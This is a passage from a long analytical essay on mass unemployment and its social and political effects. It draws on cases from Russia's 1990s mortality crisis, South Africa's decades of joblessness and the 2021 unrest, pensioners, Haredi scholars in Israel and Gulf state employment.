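The rise in deaths was smaller in countries where more people belonged to social organisations, and where more than 45% did, it was too small to distinguish from chance. Clubs in Germany had helped the Nazis recruit around 1930, so social ties that protect people's health may also be politically dangerous.

John Earle and Scott Gehlbach replied in a 2010 letter to the *Lancet*, *Did Mass Privatisation Really Increase Post-Communist Mortality?* They reran the analysis for the former Soviet Union, the only region where the original study had found the link. They corrected the coding of which countries were mass privatisers, allowed a year or two for privatisation to affect deaths, and allowed each country its own long-run mortality trend. Each change weakened the link substantially, and any two together removed it. The first correction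 is hard to argue with. The third is more debatable, because a separate trend for each country can also absorb part of a real effect that builds up over several years.

In *Mass Privatisation and the Post-Communist Mortality Crisis*, Earle and Gehlbach (2010) found no evidence that privatisation raised deaths across Russia's regions in the early 1990s, and little support for the claim that it did so through unemployment. Earle had already challenged the unemployment explanation in a column for CEPR, a network of economists. He and two colleagues followed nearly every manufacturing firm inherited from the socialist period in Hungary, Romania, Russia and Ukraine, for up to twenty years. Firms sold to domestic owners employed about as many people as similar state-owned firms, and those sold to foreigners usually grew. In Russia, privatised firms kept slightly more workers than state-owned ones.

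### Twenty single-industry towns

National averages cannot show whether the people who died lived where privatisation happened, so *The effect of rapid privatisation on mortality in mono-industrial towns* (Azarova, Irdam and colleagues, 2017) compared twenty towns in European Russia that each depended on one large enterprise. In ten of them the enterprise was almost entirely privatised within two years, and in the other ten it was privatised gradually. The researchers matched the two groups on population, income, health care, pollution and death rates before the reforms.

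In 2014 and 2015 interviewers asked nearly 14,000 residents about their parents, siblings and partners. Among working-age men, 534 of 5,018 in the fast towns died between 1992 and 1998 (10.6%), compared with 656 of 7,068 in the slow towns (9.3%). After adjustments for age, education, occupation, drinking and other differences, mortality was 13% higher in the fast towns (margin of error 1% to 26%). In other versions of the analysis, the gap was as large as 21%. Death rates in the two groups of towns had not differed from 1985 to 1991, which makes it less likely that the fast towns were already unhealthier.

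This is better evidence than the comparison of countries, though respondents had to remember events from twenty years earlier, and the study did not cover people who had moved away. Men without work were about 40% more likely to die than unskilled manual workers, although some had probably stopped working because they were ill. But 13% of the men in both groups of towns had no job in the 1990s, so if privatisation did raise deaths in the fast towns, it must mostly have done so in ways other than unemployment. Azarova and colleagues suggest stress and the loss of the housing, health care and other services that the enterprises had provided.

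### Alcohol as the rival explanation

In 1985 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev cut state production of alcohol, raised its price and restricted its sale. Bhattacharya, Gathmann and Miller (2012), in *The Gorbachev Anti-Alcohol Campaign and Russia's Mortality Crisis*, estimate that this prevented about 400,000 deaths a year. The campaign officially ended in 1988, but drinking did not return to its earlier level until the early 1990s, when the economy was also collapsing. Some of the people who died then may have been heavy drinkers who would have died a few years earlier without the campaign.

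To test this, Bhattacharya and colleagues compiled data on 77 Russian regions. Regions that drank the most before 1985 had the largest falls in deaths during the campaign and the largest rises afterwards. This pattern held after the researchers allowed for local output, employment and the growth of private manufacturing. They conclude that the end of the campaign explains a large share of the crisis. Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic also went through economic transitions, but they had no such campaign and no similar surge in deaths.

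Danilova, Shkolnikov and colleagues (2020), in *The changing relation between alcohol and life expectancy in Russia in 1965–2017*, used deaths from alcohol poisoning to gauge harmful drinking. Between 1984 and 2003, yearly changes in these deaths and in male life expectancy had a correlation of −0.95, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Poisoning caused less than 2% of deaths, so poisoning deaths must have risen and fallen with something that killed many more people.

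But people may have drunk more because of the upheaval in their lives. *Deindustrialization and the Postsocialist Mortality Crisis* (Scheiring, Azarova and colleagues, 2021) found that, across 514 Russian towns, men's death rates rose more where more industrial jobs were lost. Drinking also rose more in those towns, whatever the price of alcohol. Hungary lost an even larger share of its industrial jobs than Russia, and its total employment fell by 22% between 1989 and 1995. Yet men's life expectancy fell by about a year and a half in Hungary, compared with seven years in Russia. Scheiring and colleagues attribute Hungary's smaller decline to its social and economic policies, though Hungary also didn't have an anti-alcohol campaign that ended, as Russia did.

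Brainerd and Cutler attributed about a quarter of the rise in Russian deaths to alcohol. They also found that deaths rose more in countries where the minimum wage fell further behind average pay. Russia's minimum wage fell from about a third of the average wage to under 6%, which may have made people fear destitution. They could not explain a large part of the increase in deaths.

After 1994, deaths and unemployment moved in opposite directions. Men's life expectancy recovered to 61.3 years in 1998, while unemployment and wage arrears were rising. Life expectancy then fell to 58.5 by 2002, while the economy recovered and unemployment came down. Changes in drinking match these swings much better than changes in unemployment do. There is good evidence that drinking caused much of the mortality crisis, and reasonable evidence that economic upheaval made some people drink more. Unemployment itself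 probably played a small part, since few Russians had lost their jobs when deaths rose fastest.

### Crime, unpaid soldiers and the shelling of parliament

Scheiring and colleagues report that homicides in Russia rose 3.2-fold between 1989 and 1995. Gangs sold "protection" to businesses that could not rely on the police or the courts. A 1994 report for President Boris Yeltsin estimated that about three-quarters of private firms paid for it, though such a figure can only be a guess. The sociologist Vadim Volkov traced many of the gangs to boxers and wrestlers, veterans of the Soviet war in Afghanistan and former security officers. The Soviet state had employed or supported many of these men, so job loss contributed to organised crime. But the gangs recruited people skilled in violence, who were a tiny fraction of the population.

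The worst political violence came in October 1993. Yeltsin and the parliament had been arguing over economic reform and who was in charge. On 21 September he dissolved the parliament, which the constitution did not allow, and its members voted to remove him. Armed supporters of the parliament stormed the mayor's office and attacked the television centre on 3 October. The next day tanks shelled the parliament building. The official death toll was 147. In December voters approved a new constitution that gave the president more power.

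Unemployment was then only about 6%. Some of the crowd had certainly suffered from the reforms, but the leaders on both sides were politicians and officers competing for power, the kind of divided elite that Goldstone's theory requires. The Soviet Union had collapsed in 1991, before most of the job losses.

By the mid-1990s the Russian government was months behind in paying soldiers, teachers, doctors and pensioners. Staff at thousands of schools went on strike in 1997, and unpaid miners blocked the Trans-Siberian railway in May 1998. Wage arrears reached $3.8 billion after that year's financial crisis, according to The Moscow Times, and were an issue in Vladimir Putin's 2000 election campaign.

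Even so, most unpaid Russians never protested. The political scientist Debra Javeline surveyed about 2,000 adults in 1998 and found that people who could say who was responsible for the unpaid wages were more likely to protest. It was hard to tell who was responsible, because managers blamed customers who had not paid, customers blamed the government, and the government blamed firms for not paying their taxes.

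### A state that could not collect taxes

In 1997 the federal government collected only about a tenth of national income in taxes, and firms paid part of that in goods or by cancelling debts the government owed them. Some regions withheld revenue. Chechnya had declared independence in 1991, and Moscow failed to regain control of it in the 1994–1996 war. RFE/RL quotes Michel Camdessus, then head of the International Monetary Fund, on "the decomposition of the state" that came with the end of communism.

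Pensioners had no jobs to lose, so studying them helps separate the effects of a failing state from those of lost work. Robert Jensen and Kaspar Richter compared Russian pensioners whose payments stopped for months in 1996 with others whose payments continued. Those who went unpaid ate less and bought less medicine, and the men among them were more likely to die in the next two years.

Russia's government was short of revenue partly because production had fallen, and factories without customers paid neither wages nor taxes. Eastern Germany lost a larger share of its jobs, but its police, courts and benefit offices kept working because western Germany supplied the money and many of the officials. Without that help, the collapse of industry would probably have bankrupted any government there too.

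A weak state does not explain everything either. Murders fell between 1994 and 1998 while the government's finances worsened, then rose until about 2002 as those finances improved. Murders followed changes in drinking more closely than changes in public finances. Unpaid wages and lawlessness in business are easier to attribute to the state's weakness, because the government failed to pay its own debts and could not make others pay theirs.

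Eastern Germany had widespread withdrawal and some local disorder in the early 1990s, but its new constitutional order held. Employment fell by about 3.5 million between 1989 and 1993, from 9.7 million. People who lost their jobs lived on unemployment benefit, early retirement payments, public works and training allowances, funded largely by western German taxpayers. Russia had severe withdrawal and disorder. Its regime failed in 1993, and the state partly failed, since it could not reliably pay its employees or govern Chechnya. Unemployment peaked in 1999 at about ten million people, or 14% of the labour force, and millions more had jobs that paid late or hardly at all. They got by on garden plots, second jobs, relatives and whatever wages and pensions arrived.

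## South Africa since 1994: decades of very high unemployment

Unemployment in eastern Germany and Russia rose quickly in the 1990s and later fell, but in South Africa it has stayed high for more than thirty years. The rate was already about 20% in 1994, when the first election open to all races ended apartheid, the system of legal segregation under white rule. By 2026 it had risen to about a third. No other country of its size comes closer to mass permanent unemployment.

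| | Unemployment rate | Broad unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | about 20% | about 31% |
| Early 2003 | about 31% | about 42% |
| Late 2008 | 21.5% | just under 30% |
| Late 2021 | 35.3% | 46.2% |
| July–September 2026 | 33.7% | 44.0% |

The 1994 figures are the least certain because the household surveys of the 1990s often changed their samples and questions. BusinessTech's *South Africa's 30-year employment disaster* puts unemployment that year at 20%, but the numbers in *30-Year Macroeconomic Overview of South Africa*, by BER, an economics institute at Stellenbosch University, imply about 13%. In 2025 the statistics office replaced its broad rate with a slightly different one, but the figure hardly changed.

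Unemployment fell by about nine percentage points between 2003 and 2008. Part of the fall may be due to a new survey introduced in 2008, but BER reports that jobs grew by more than 3% a year in the six years before the global financial crisis. Many people who had seemed permanently unemployable therefore found work when employers were hiring. *Labour market trends in South Africa in 2009–19* (2024) describes how these gains were lost over the next decade. The pandemic then pushed unemployment to a record high.

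According to SAnews' *Unemployment marginally increases in third quarter* (2026), 8.6 million people were unemployed in the latest survey, another 3.7 million had given up looking for work, and 16.8 million were employed. The employment rate for people aged 15 to 64 was therefore about 40%. Excluding students, it was about 46%, compared with 77% in the former British coalfields.

The unemployment rate for people aged 15 to 34 was 47.3%. Earlier in the year, the rate for those aged 15 to 24 was 60.9%, according to Stats SA's *South Africa’s Youth and the Labour Market in Q1 2026*. Most people of that age are studying, so the unemployed made up only about 16% of the age group. But 10.1% had a job, and 37.6% were neither working nor in education or training.

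In mid-2026, 78% of South Africa's unemployed had been looking for work for more than a year. About 44% had never had a job, unlike the displaced workers of Marienthal and Hickory, and another 24% had last worked more than five years earlier. *A generation on hold?* (2025) found that more than a fifth of young people who were searching for work and not studying had been searching for over five years.

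### How a labour shortage became a surplus

For much of the twentieth century, South African employers complained that they had too few workers. White farmers and mine owners wanted cheap Black labour, and the government helped provide it by taking land from Black people and restricting where they could live and work. Police could arrest Black people who were in a city without permission and send them to farms or back to rural reserves, later called homelands.

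Seekings and Nattrass argue in *Class, Race, and Inequality in South Africa* that large-scale open unemployment began in the 1970s. Early in the decade, Black workers' wages rose quickly after strikes in manufacturing, and the mines raised pay to attract more South Africans when Malawi stopped sending recruits. Within a few years jobs were scarce. At one labour office, 300 vacancies drew 4,000 applicants, and at another the crowd flattened the fence when officials announced openings. But long searches were still unusual. In a 1977 survey, 70% of unemployed urban men had been looking for work for three months or less.

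Some economists think the labour surplus began earlier and stayed hidden on overcrowded homeland farms. Seekings and Nattrass reply that the estimates behind this view measure underused farm labour, not people who were looking for jobs and failing to find them. In either case, apartheid left millions of people far from any employer, with schooling that the government had deliberately kept poor. The Eastern Cape, which contains two former homelands, had a broad unemployment rate of 54% in mid-2026, compared with 26% in the Western Cape.

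### Insiders and outsiders

Seekings and Nattrass, a political scientist and an economist at the University of Cape Town, argue that South African policy has always protected a group of insiders at the expense of outsiders. Under apartheid the insiders were white people, who had skilled jobs reserved for them by law, better government schooling and favourable wage rules. By the 1970s most white people had enough education and property to do well without this protection. Black workers were forming strong unions, and the wage rules began to protect them instead of white workers. The outsiders were now the Black unemployed, especially in rural areas.

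On this account, the end of apartheid opened the insider group to more people without changing how it worked. The Labour Relations Act of 1995 allowed unions and large employers to agree on minimum wages for an industry, which the government could impose on smaller firms that had not taken part in the talks. In *Abandoning Labour-Intensive Growth*, Nattrass, who served on a government commission on labour policy at the time, recalls its conclusion that new formal jobs were most likely to come from lower-wage industries such as clothing and tourism. Seekings (2003), in *Do South Africa's Unemployed Constitute an Underclass?*, blames unemployment on weak growth and on policies that raised productivity and wages for fewer and fewer workers.

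In *SA needs wage flexibility in its bid to create jobs*, Nattrass and Seekings (2018) recommend creating many more low-paid jobs. Unions reply that this would give the poor worse jobs and drag down other people's pay. Early studies of the national minimum wage, introduced in 2019, found no large job losses, although many employers did not comply with it.

High wages in large firms cannot be the only cause of South Africa's unemployment, because they don't explain why so few of the jobless turned to street trading and other informal work, where nobody enforces wage agreements. BER reports that about a third of South African jobs are informal, compared with just over half in similar middle-income countries. The economists Geeta Kingdon and John Knight found that the unemployed were much poorer than informal workers, which suggests that something other than choice kept them out of informal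 work. Apartheid had suppressed Black businesses and put townships far from customers, and small traders also face crime and competition from supermarket chains. Wage rules may still have reduced employment in industries such as clothing.

Race still matters more than the shift from race to class might suggest. Unemployment among Black Africans was 37.6% in mid-2026. Ranchhod, Espi-Sanchis and Kerr (2025), in *Labour Policy in South Africa*, found that racial gaps in employment and earnings had never narrowed meaningfully, even though Black South Africans had become much better educated. White people had gained more degrees over the same period, and the earnings advantage of a degree had grown.

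### Living on other people's money

South Africa has no general unemployment benefit. An insurance fund pays people for a limited time after they lose a job, but someone who has never worked cannot claim from it. Until 2020, a healthy adult without work usually received nothing from the state in their own right. The unemployed lived on wages, pensions and child grants that other members of their households received.

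In 1993, according to Seekings, almost half of the unemployed lived with someone who had a job. They were more likely to find work than the rest, because South Africans mostly hear of jobs through friends and relatives. Seekings uses the word "underclass" only for unemployed people who have no such contacts, and their households were poorer and less satisfied with life than those of other unemployed people.

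The main grants go only to people with low incomes who are elderly, disabled or caring for children. In 2025 the old-age pension was R2,310 a month (about $130) and the child grant was R560. In May 2020 the government added a relief grant of R350 for unemployed adults with almost no income. It was meant to last six months, but the government has kept extending it and raised it to R370 in 2024. Campaigners want to make it a permanent basic income, an idea also proposed as a response to AI.

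Suppose a grandmother lives with two jobless adults and three children. Her pension and the three child grants come to R3,990 a month. If both adults also receive the relief grant, the household has R4,730, or R788 per person, roughly the official cost of enough food to stay healthy. If the grandmother dies, the other five have R484 each.

About 13 million children, 4 million pensioners and a million disabled people receive grants, and more than 8 million adults receive the relief grant. More than four in ten residents receive a payment. The grants cost about R285 billion in 2025–26, or just under 4% of national income. In 1990 the Netherlands spent 4.2% of its national income on fewer than a million disability claimants. South Africa reaches many times as many people because its payments are so small. Families also send money from the cities to the countryside, though the amounts have become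 less reliable as jobs have grown harder to find.

### Effects on hunger, job search and protest

The grants reduce hunger. Esther Duflo compared children living with women just above and just below pension age in the early 1990s, after the government had sharply increased pensions for Black people. Girls who lived with a woman receiving the pension were heavier for their height and taller for their age. Pensions paid to men had no such effect. During the pandemic, the share of households that had run out of money for food in the past month fell from 47% in April 2020 to 37% by the middle of the year, before rising again. The relief grant and temporary increases in the other grants probably contributed to the fall, but the lockdown was also easing.

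Studies disagree more about how the grants affect work. Marianne Bertrand, Sendhil Mullainathan and Douglas Miller found that working-age people, particularly men, worked fewer hours if they lived with a pensioner. But they compared households at one moment and did not count members who had moved away. Cally Ardington, Anne Case and Victoria Hosegood followed households in rural KwaZulu-Natal over time and found that when someone began to receive a pension, other adults became slightly more likely to have a job. The pension paid for them to travel to cities and look for work while the grandparent took care of the children. Timothy Köhler and Haroon Bhorat found that the relief grant also increased job search and slightly increased employment. Such small payments seem to help people look for work more than they discourage it.

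It is harder to tell whether the grants reduce protest. The number of grants rose from about 3 million in the late 1990s to more than 16 million by 2014, while local protests became more common. This is evidence against the idea that transfers reduce protest, though there might have been even more protests without the grants.

### Fewer voters and less trust

Turnout among registered voters in South African elections fell gradually from 89% in 1999 to 59% in 2024. Many younger people have never registered, so only about four in ten adults voted in 2024.

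Afrobarometer, which surveys public opinion across Africa, found in 2006 that 69% of South Africans trusted the president. By mid-2021 only 38% did, and about a quarter trusted parliament. In the 2021 survey, two-thirds said they would give up elections if an unelected government could provide safety, housing and jobs. Unemployment is unlikely to be the only reason for the fall in trust. Jacob Zuma was president for nine of the years between the two surveys, and during that time his associates took over much of the state for private gain.

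*What South Africa’s latest unemployment figures mean for a generation still waiting*, a North-West University article, reports that registered marriages and unions fell from 143,279 in 2015 to 102,373 in 2024, but warns against treating joblessness as the cause. Living together has become more common, and many families cannot afford the customary payment to the bride's relatives. Health figures are even less useful for judging the effects of unemployment, because AIDS cut life expectancy steeply in the 1990s and treatment later restored it.

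Democratic institutions have remained in place. The African National Congress (ANC), which had governed since 1994, lost its majority in the 2024 election, accepted the result and formed a coalition with its largest rival. Seekings (2013) argued in *Democracy, Poverty and Inclusive Growth in South Africa since 1994* that democracy had provided only a weak push towards policies that help the poor. If he is right, jobless voters had a reason not to vote.

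### Murder, local protests and attacks on foreigners

South Africa has one of the highest murder rates in the world, but the rate has not followed unemployment.

| | Murders per 100,000 people | Unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1994–95 | about 67 | about 20% |
| 2011–12 | about 30 | about 25% |
| 2022–23 | about 45 | about 33% |

The murder rate fell by more than half while unemployment rose, then rose by half as unemployment increased further. Political violence at the end of apartheid explains only some of the early murders. Stricter gun laws after 2000 probably contributed to the fall, while the decline of the police under Zuma and the spread of organised extortion probably contributed to the later rise. Long-term unemployment may keep violence high by leaving many young men idle, but it cannot explain the fall in the murder rate.

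Since about 2004, residents of poor areas have often blocked roads and burned tyres over water, electricity, housing and corrupt councillors. Municipal IQ, a research firm, counted 237 major protests against local governments in 2018, then a record. Most protests have been peaceful. Carin Runciman and her colleagues classed about 80% of the protests in police records from 1997 to 2013 as orderly. The deadliest police shooting of protesters in the period was at Marikana in 2012, when police killed 34 striking platinum miners. The miners had jobs, as did most of the strikers whom police and soldiers killed in the United States in the 1930s.

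In May 2008 mobs attacked migrants from other African countries, whom they accused of taking jobs and houses. At least 62 people died, about a third of them South Africans, and more than 100,000 fled their homes. Attacks have continued, including deadly ones in 2015 and 2019. Jean Pierre Misago compared places that had attacks with equally poor places nearby that had none. He found poverty and resentment in both, but where there was violence, it had usually been organised by local leaders or groups who stood to gain power or business.

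### July 2021

On 29 June 2021, the Constitutional Court sentenced former president Zuma to 15 months in prison for refusing to testify to a corruption inquiry. He surrendered on the night of 7 July. His supporters began blocking roads in his home province, KwaZulu-Natal, and two nights later people burned more than twenty lorries on the motorway between Durban and Johannesburg.

Over the weekend the protests turned into looting. Crowds emptied shopping centres and warehouses around Durban and Pietermaritzburg, and then in Johannesburg and the neighbouring townships. Some people destroyed mobile phone towers and stole ammunition from a container in Durban. The police were heavily outnumbered and in some places ran out of rubber bullets. In many areas residents, taxi operators and private guards set up their own roadblocks. In Phoenix, a mainly Indian suburb of Durban, armed residents shot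 at Black people they took for looters, and 36 people died in and around the suburb.

President Cyril Ramaphosa sent in 2,500 soldiers on 12 July. This was too few, and two days later the government asked for 25,000. Most places were quiet again by 18 July. In all, 354 people died, many from gunfire or in crushes inside shops. Looters hit about 3,000 shops, and estimates of the damage reached R50 billion, nearly 1% of national income. The state-owned company that insures against riots needed more than R20 billion from the Treasury to pay all the claims.

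Ramaphosa called the unrest a failed insurrection, though his defence minister first denied that it was one. He appointed a panel of three experts, led by the political scientist Sandy Africa, which reported in early 2022 that the intelligence services had failed to foresee organised violence, that the police had responded badly, and that the cabinet had to accept responsibility. The panel identified factional fights within the ANC as a serious source of instability, and also blamed poverty, youth unemployment, the hardship of the lockdown and years of neglect of local services. It did not identify the planners. The South African Human Rights Commission later also found signs of orchestration but could not establish who was behind it.

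### Organisers and poverty

Unemployment does not explain when or where the violence started. It had been above 30% for months, and the Eastern Cape, with the highest rate of any province, stayed almost entirely quiet. The unrest was largely limited to KwaZulu-Natal, where Zuma was most popular, and parts of Gauteng, which includes Johannesburg and has many migrants from KwaZulu-Natal. Organisers can also explain early targets such as the motorway and the WhatsApp messages urging people to shut down KwaZulu-Natal.

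But a faction of the ANC could not have ordered tens of thousands of people into the shops. Most of the looters had no part in its quarrel and took food, clothes and household goods. Without mass poverty, the unrest would probably have been limited to Zuma's supporters burning some lorries and clashing with police. His arrest was probably also necessary for looting on such a scale that month, since the same poor people had not done so the month before. Not all the looters were poor, though, and some drove away with furniture. Once the police had lost control, taking goods carried little risk for anyone.

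The loss of the relief grant may also have played a part, though no study has shown that it drew people into the looting. The government had let the grant lapse at the end of April, ten weeks before the unrest, leaving millions of jobless adults with no income of their own. The riots in Suffolk in 1765 also followed a change in support for people who had long been poor. On 25 July the government announced that it would bring the grant back, and it has been renewed ever since. This is consistent with Piven and Cloward's claim that the poor win concessions by causing trouble, although businesses, unions and charities had also been campaigning for the grant's return.

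### A lasting arrangement or a slow decline

South Africa is strong evidence that a society can survive for decades with about a third of its labour force unemployed. It has held seven national elections since 1994, its courts jailed a former president, and the army stayed out of politics. The government still collects about a quarter of national income in taxes, without a rich partner like western Germany. Russia's federal government collected about a tenth in 1997. However, BER notes that only about seven million South Africans submit income tax returns.

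Part of the explanation may be that most of the unemployed never had a good job to lose. Gurr would have expected them to be calmer than people who had lost one, so a country that suddenly lost a third of its jobs could react differently. Unemployment also rarely affects every member of a household, so wages and pensions reach far more people than one would expect from the figures. An economy where the relatives were jobless too would lack this support.

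South Africa also shows signs of slow decline. Average income per person is lower than in the early 2010s. Public debt has grown from about a quarter of national income in 2008 to more than three-quarters, and the government now spends more on interest than on grants. The country has more than 500,000 active private security guards, about three times the number of police employees. People who can afford it pay for their own safety, schools and electricity, so they have less reason to care whether the public versions work.

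It is hard to tell how much unemployment contributed to this decline. Corruption and mismanagement damaged the electricity company, the railways and the police, and their failures then put people out of work. The decline has also been uneven. The worst power cuts ended in 2024, and the murder rate is still well below its 1994 level. Mass unemployment has probably made the state's problems harder to fix, because it reduces tax revenue and increases demand for grants. The events of 2021 suggest that the greater danger is a divided elite in a country with many desperate people, which is consistent with Goldstone's theory. The ANC's quarrel might have been a minor matter in a country with fewer desperate people.

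South Africa has had widespread withdrawal and lasting disorder, but its regime has not failed. The state failed locally in July 2021, when police lost control of parts of two provinces for about a week. In late 2026, 8.6 million people were looking for work, and another 4.6 million, most of whom had stopped looking, were in or near the labour force. They lived on relatives' wages, informal work, money from family elsewhere, and grants that cost a little under 4% of national income.

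## Pensioners, Haredi scholars, Gulf citizens and the Eastern Cherokee: life without ordinary jobs

Jobless people in South Africa, like those in Marienthal, lacked a wage, a recognised place in society and a daily purpose all at once, so we can't tell from either case which lack did the most harm. Four other groups help to separate the effects of each. Pensioners have an income but no job. Many Haredi (ultra-Orthodox Jewish) men in Israel study religious texts instead of working. Most working citizens of the Gulf oil states hold government jobs that exist partly to share out oil money. Every member of the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, a tribe in North Carolina, receives a share of casino profits, whether or not they work.

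### Retirement and unemployment

In 2025 Japan had about 36 million people aged 65 or over, roughly a third of its adults. Only about one in four of them worked, so some 27 million older people, a quarter of all adults, had no job. By comparison, about one in six American adults was unemployed in 1933. Japan's pensioners strain the public finances, but they are not regarded as a threat to the state. A country can therefore maintain public order with a very large population out of work, at least when those people are old.

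Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2011), in *Changing Identity*, tested whether old people simply care less about work by following the same people into retirement. They used life satisfaction ratings from 1984 to 2009, on a scale from 0 to 10, from the German household survey that recorded the fall in eastern Germans' satisfaction. They compared 696 people who had been unemployed for at least two years before retiring with about 2,100 who had retired from a job.

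| | Retired from long-term unemployment | Retired from a job |
|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction, year before retiring | 6.12 | 7.17 |
| Life satisfaction, first year retired | 6.47 | 7.16 |
| Monthly income, adjusted for household size, year before | €1,208 | €1,944 |
| Monthly income, first year retired | €1,283 | €1,880 |
| Satisfaction with health, year before | 5.27 | 6.01 |
| Satisfaction with health, first year retired | 5.46 | 6.15 |

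The unemployed became more satisfied when they retired, although they had no more free time than before and only slightly more money. Hetschko and colleagues explain this with a theory of identity from the economists George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton, in which people's well-being depends partly on whether they live up to what society expects of someone like them. Society expects a healthy person of 55 to work but not a pensioner, so an unemployed person who retires is no longer failing to meet that expectation.

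People who retired from a job were on average as satisfied afterwards as before, with nearly equal numbers becoming more and less satisfied. But the study included only people who did not intend to work again, which leaves out some who regretted retiring.

Retirement closed only about a third of the gap in satisfaction between the two groups, and the formerly unemployed still had less money, worse health and less education. After adjustment for such differences, men who retired from unemployment and had no earlier spells of it gained about 0.4 points more than men who retired from a job, while women in the same position gained almost nothing extra. The pension may also have helped because it was secure. Many of the long-term unemployed had been living on means-tested benefits, and a pensioner no longer has to satisfy an employment office. Hetschko and colleagues allowed for income and for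 whether people had been looking for work, but not for how secure the income felt.

According to IZA World of Labor's *Unemployment and happiness*, unemployment does more non-financial than financial harm, and a main cause of the non-financial harm is that being out of work violates the social norm of working. Andreas Knabe and colleagues had earlier found that the long-term unemployed felt about as many good and bad emotions over a day as people with jobs, because they spent more of the day on things they enjoyed. But they were much less satisfied with their lives as a whole.

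If unemployment hurts because it breaks a norm of working, it should hurt less where it is common. Clark (2003) tested this in *Unemployment as a Social Norm*, using seven years of a British survey that included a questionnaire on mental well-being. Unemployed people felt better when more people in their region were out of work, or when their partner or others in their household were. The link was much stronger for men. Other economists have since found the same pattern in Australia, Germany and South Africa. In Switzerland, Alois Stutzer and Rafael Lalive found that unemployment did less damage to well-being in places where fewer people had voted to cut unemployment benefits.

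This counts against assuming that the harm grows in proportion to the number of jobless people, because each person may suffer less as the number rises. But Clark also found that people whose well-being fell most when they lost their jobs were less likely to stay unemployed, so where joblessness is normal, people may search less and stay unemployed longer. And the people of Marienthal became resigned even though they shared the experience of unemployment, although they were also very poor.

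### Study in place of work

Haredi Jews live by strict religious rules, mostly in their own neighbourhoods. They number about 1.45 million, or 14.3% of Israel's population, according to the *Annual Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Society in Israel* (Cahaner and Malach, 2025). About 54% of Haredi men aged 25 to 66 had jobs in 2025, up from 52% ten years earlier, compared with about 86% of other Jewish men. NEWSru.co.il's *Санкции против уклонистов привели к росту занятости мужчин-ультраортодоксов* (2026) gives 57% for the third quarter of 2026, and its headline attributes the rise to sanctions on draft evaders. The rise may not last, since The Jerusalem Post's *Lost decade* put the rate at 53% earlier in the year.

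In 2023 about 169,000 men in Israel were in full-time religious study, 83% more than ten years earlier. Single men attend a yeshiva, and married men a kollel, which usually pays a small stipend. In many Haredi neighbourhoods a man has to explain leaving the kollel for a job, while in most of Israel a healthy man of 35 has to explain not having one. Study is a religious duty in these neighbourhoods, and parents look for a promising scholar as a son-in-law. It also gives men fixed hours, a study partner and a shared purpose, which are most of what Jahoda thought a job provides besides pay. Their wives often earn the family's main income, and 81% of Haredi women have jobs.

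A third of Haredi families are poor, compared with 14% of other Jewish families. Yet 40% of Haredim volunteer, compared with 23% of other Jews, and 89% of Haredi adults give money to their community, compared with 61%. About a quarter of both Haredim and other Jews say they are satisfied with their finances. In Marienthal, unemployed people left their clubs even when membership cost almost nothing. The difference suggests that low income alone does not cause withdrawal. However, Haredi men grew up in this way of life and mostly choose to stay in it, while Marienthal's workers had no choice.

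Berman (2000), in *Sect, Subsidy, and Sacrifice*, asked why Haredi fathers of poor families in Israel study full time until the age of 40 on average. One reason was that full-time students did not have to join the army, but most kept studying long after they were exempt for other reasons. Piety does not fully explain this either, since Haredi men outside Israel rarely study full time after 25, even in the same religious streams.

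Berman treats the community as a club whose members insure one another through charity, interest-free loans and help in illness. Such a club attracts people who want the help without the obligations. Years of study keep those people out, because only a committed member would give up so much pay. The rules on dress, food and leisure have a similar effect. Like a tax on wages, they make outside earnings less useful, which gives members more reason to spend time on the community and on children.

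State support then has the perverse effect of lengthening study. Suppose a year of study costs a man 50,000 shekels in lost pay, and the community accepts a sacrifice of 100,000 shekels as proof of commitment. He must study for two years. If the state pays students 25,000 shekels a year, each year costs him only 25,000, and he must study for four years to prove the same thing. His family is no better off, and the economy has lost two more years of his work.

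The later history roughly fits. The government cut child allowances from 2003, and Haredi men's employment rose from about a third to about half by 2015. Cahaner and Malach attribute the rise to economic need and to policies that encouraged work. They think more generous support for students probably helped to end it. But Ynet's *One in eight Israelis is Haredi; decline in birth rates continues* describes research that attributes the stall partly to the army's attempts to draft Haredi men with official jobs. Drafting workers would push men back towards study, counteracting any penalties for students that push them towards work.

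### The quarrel over money and the army

The military exemption for students began with about 400 men in 1948. After the Hamas attack of October 2023, other Israelis served long periods as reservists, and many came to find the exemption intolerable. In June 2024 the High Court ruled that the government had no legal basis for exempting students. That year 2,560 Haredi men enlisted, and Cahaner and Malach think even this is an overcount, because many of them no longer considered themselves Haredi. All Israel News reports a projection that Haredim, now 23.5% of those eligible for service, will make up 40% by 2050.

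The quarrel is also about taxes, since Haredi households pay a third as much as other households in income tax, social security and health insurance. In December 2025 the Bank of Israel called the draft a defence issue with significant effects on the economy, and asked for stronger incentives in the government's conscription bill.

The two Haredi parties won 14.1% of the vote in 2022, up from 8.2% in 1992, and governments have often needed them for a majority. Both left the cabinet in July 2025 because the government had not passed an exemption law, and that October about 200,000 people rallied in Jerusalem against conscription. The Israel Democracy Institute, which publishes Cahaner and Malach's report, says the government's refusal to enforce the draft defies the court and has created an unprecedented crisis. The exemption has brought the government into conflict with the judges, but the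 Haredim are not revolting against the state.

### Government posts as a share of the oil

Kuwait's constitution requires the state to try to find work for its citizens, and about four in five employed Kuwaitis work for the government. Gulf states own the oil and could pay every citizen a dividend from the revenue, but they have distributed much of it as salaries. An office with enough work for 50 people might employ 100, pay them well for short hours and rarely dismiss anyone. Foreigners do most of the private-sector jobs for wages that few citizens would accept. Citizens also pay no income tax and receive free schooling and health care.

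A state job gives its holder an income and a respectable answer when people ask what they do, even if there is little to do. In 2016 Saudi Arabia's civil service minister said on television that state employees did no more than an hour of productive work a day, which caused an outcry. The arrangement fails people who cannot get a state job. At the time, about 12% of the Saudi labour force was unemployed, and many young people were waiting for the state to hire them.

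Oil fell from over $100 a barrel in mid-2014 to under $30 in early 2016, and Gulf governments tried to cut spending. In September 2016 Saudi Arabia cut ministers' pay by a fifth and cancelled many of the allowances that made up a large part of state employees' pay. Seven months later, after calls on social media for protests, the king restored the allowances and dismissed the civil service minister. The government said its finances had improved, and few people had protested, so it is unclear how much fear of unrest influenced the decision. When a new sales tax and higher petrol prices took effect in January 2018, the king ordered an extra 1,000 riyals a month for state employees.

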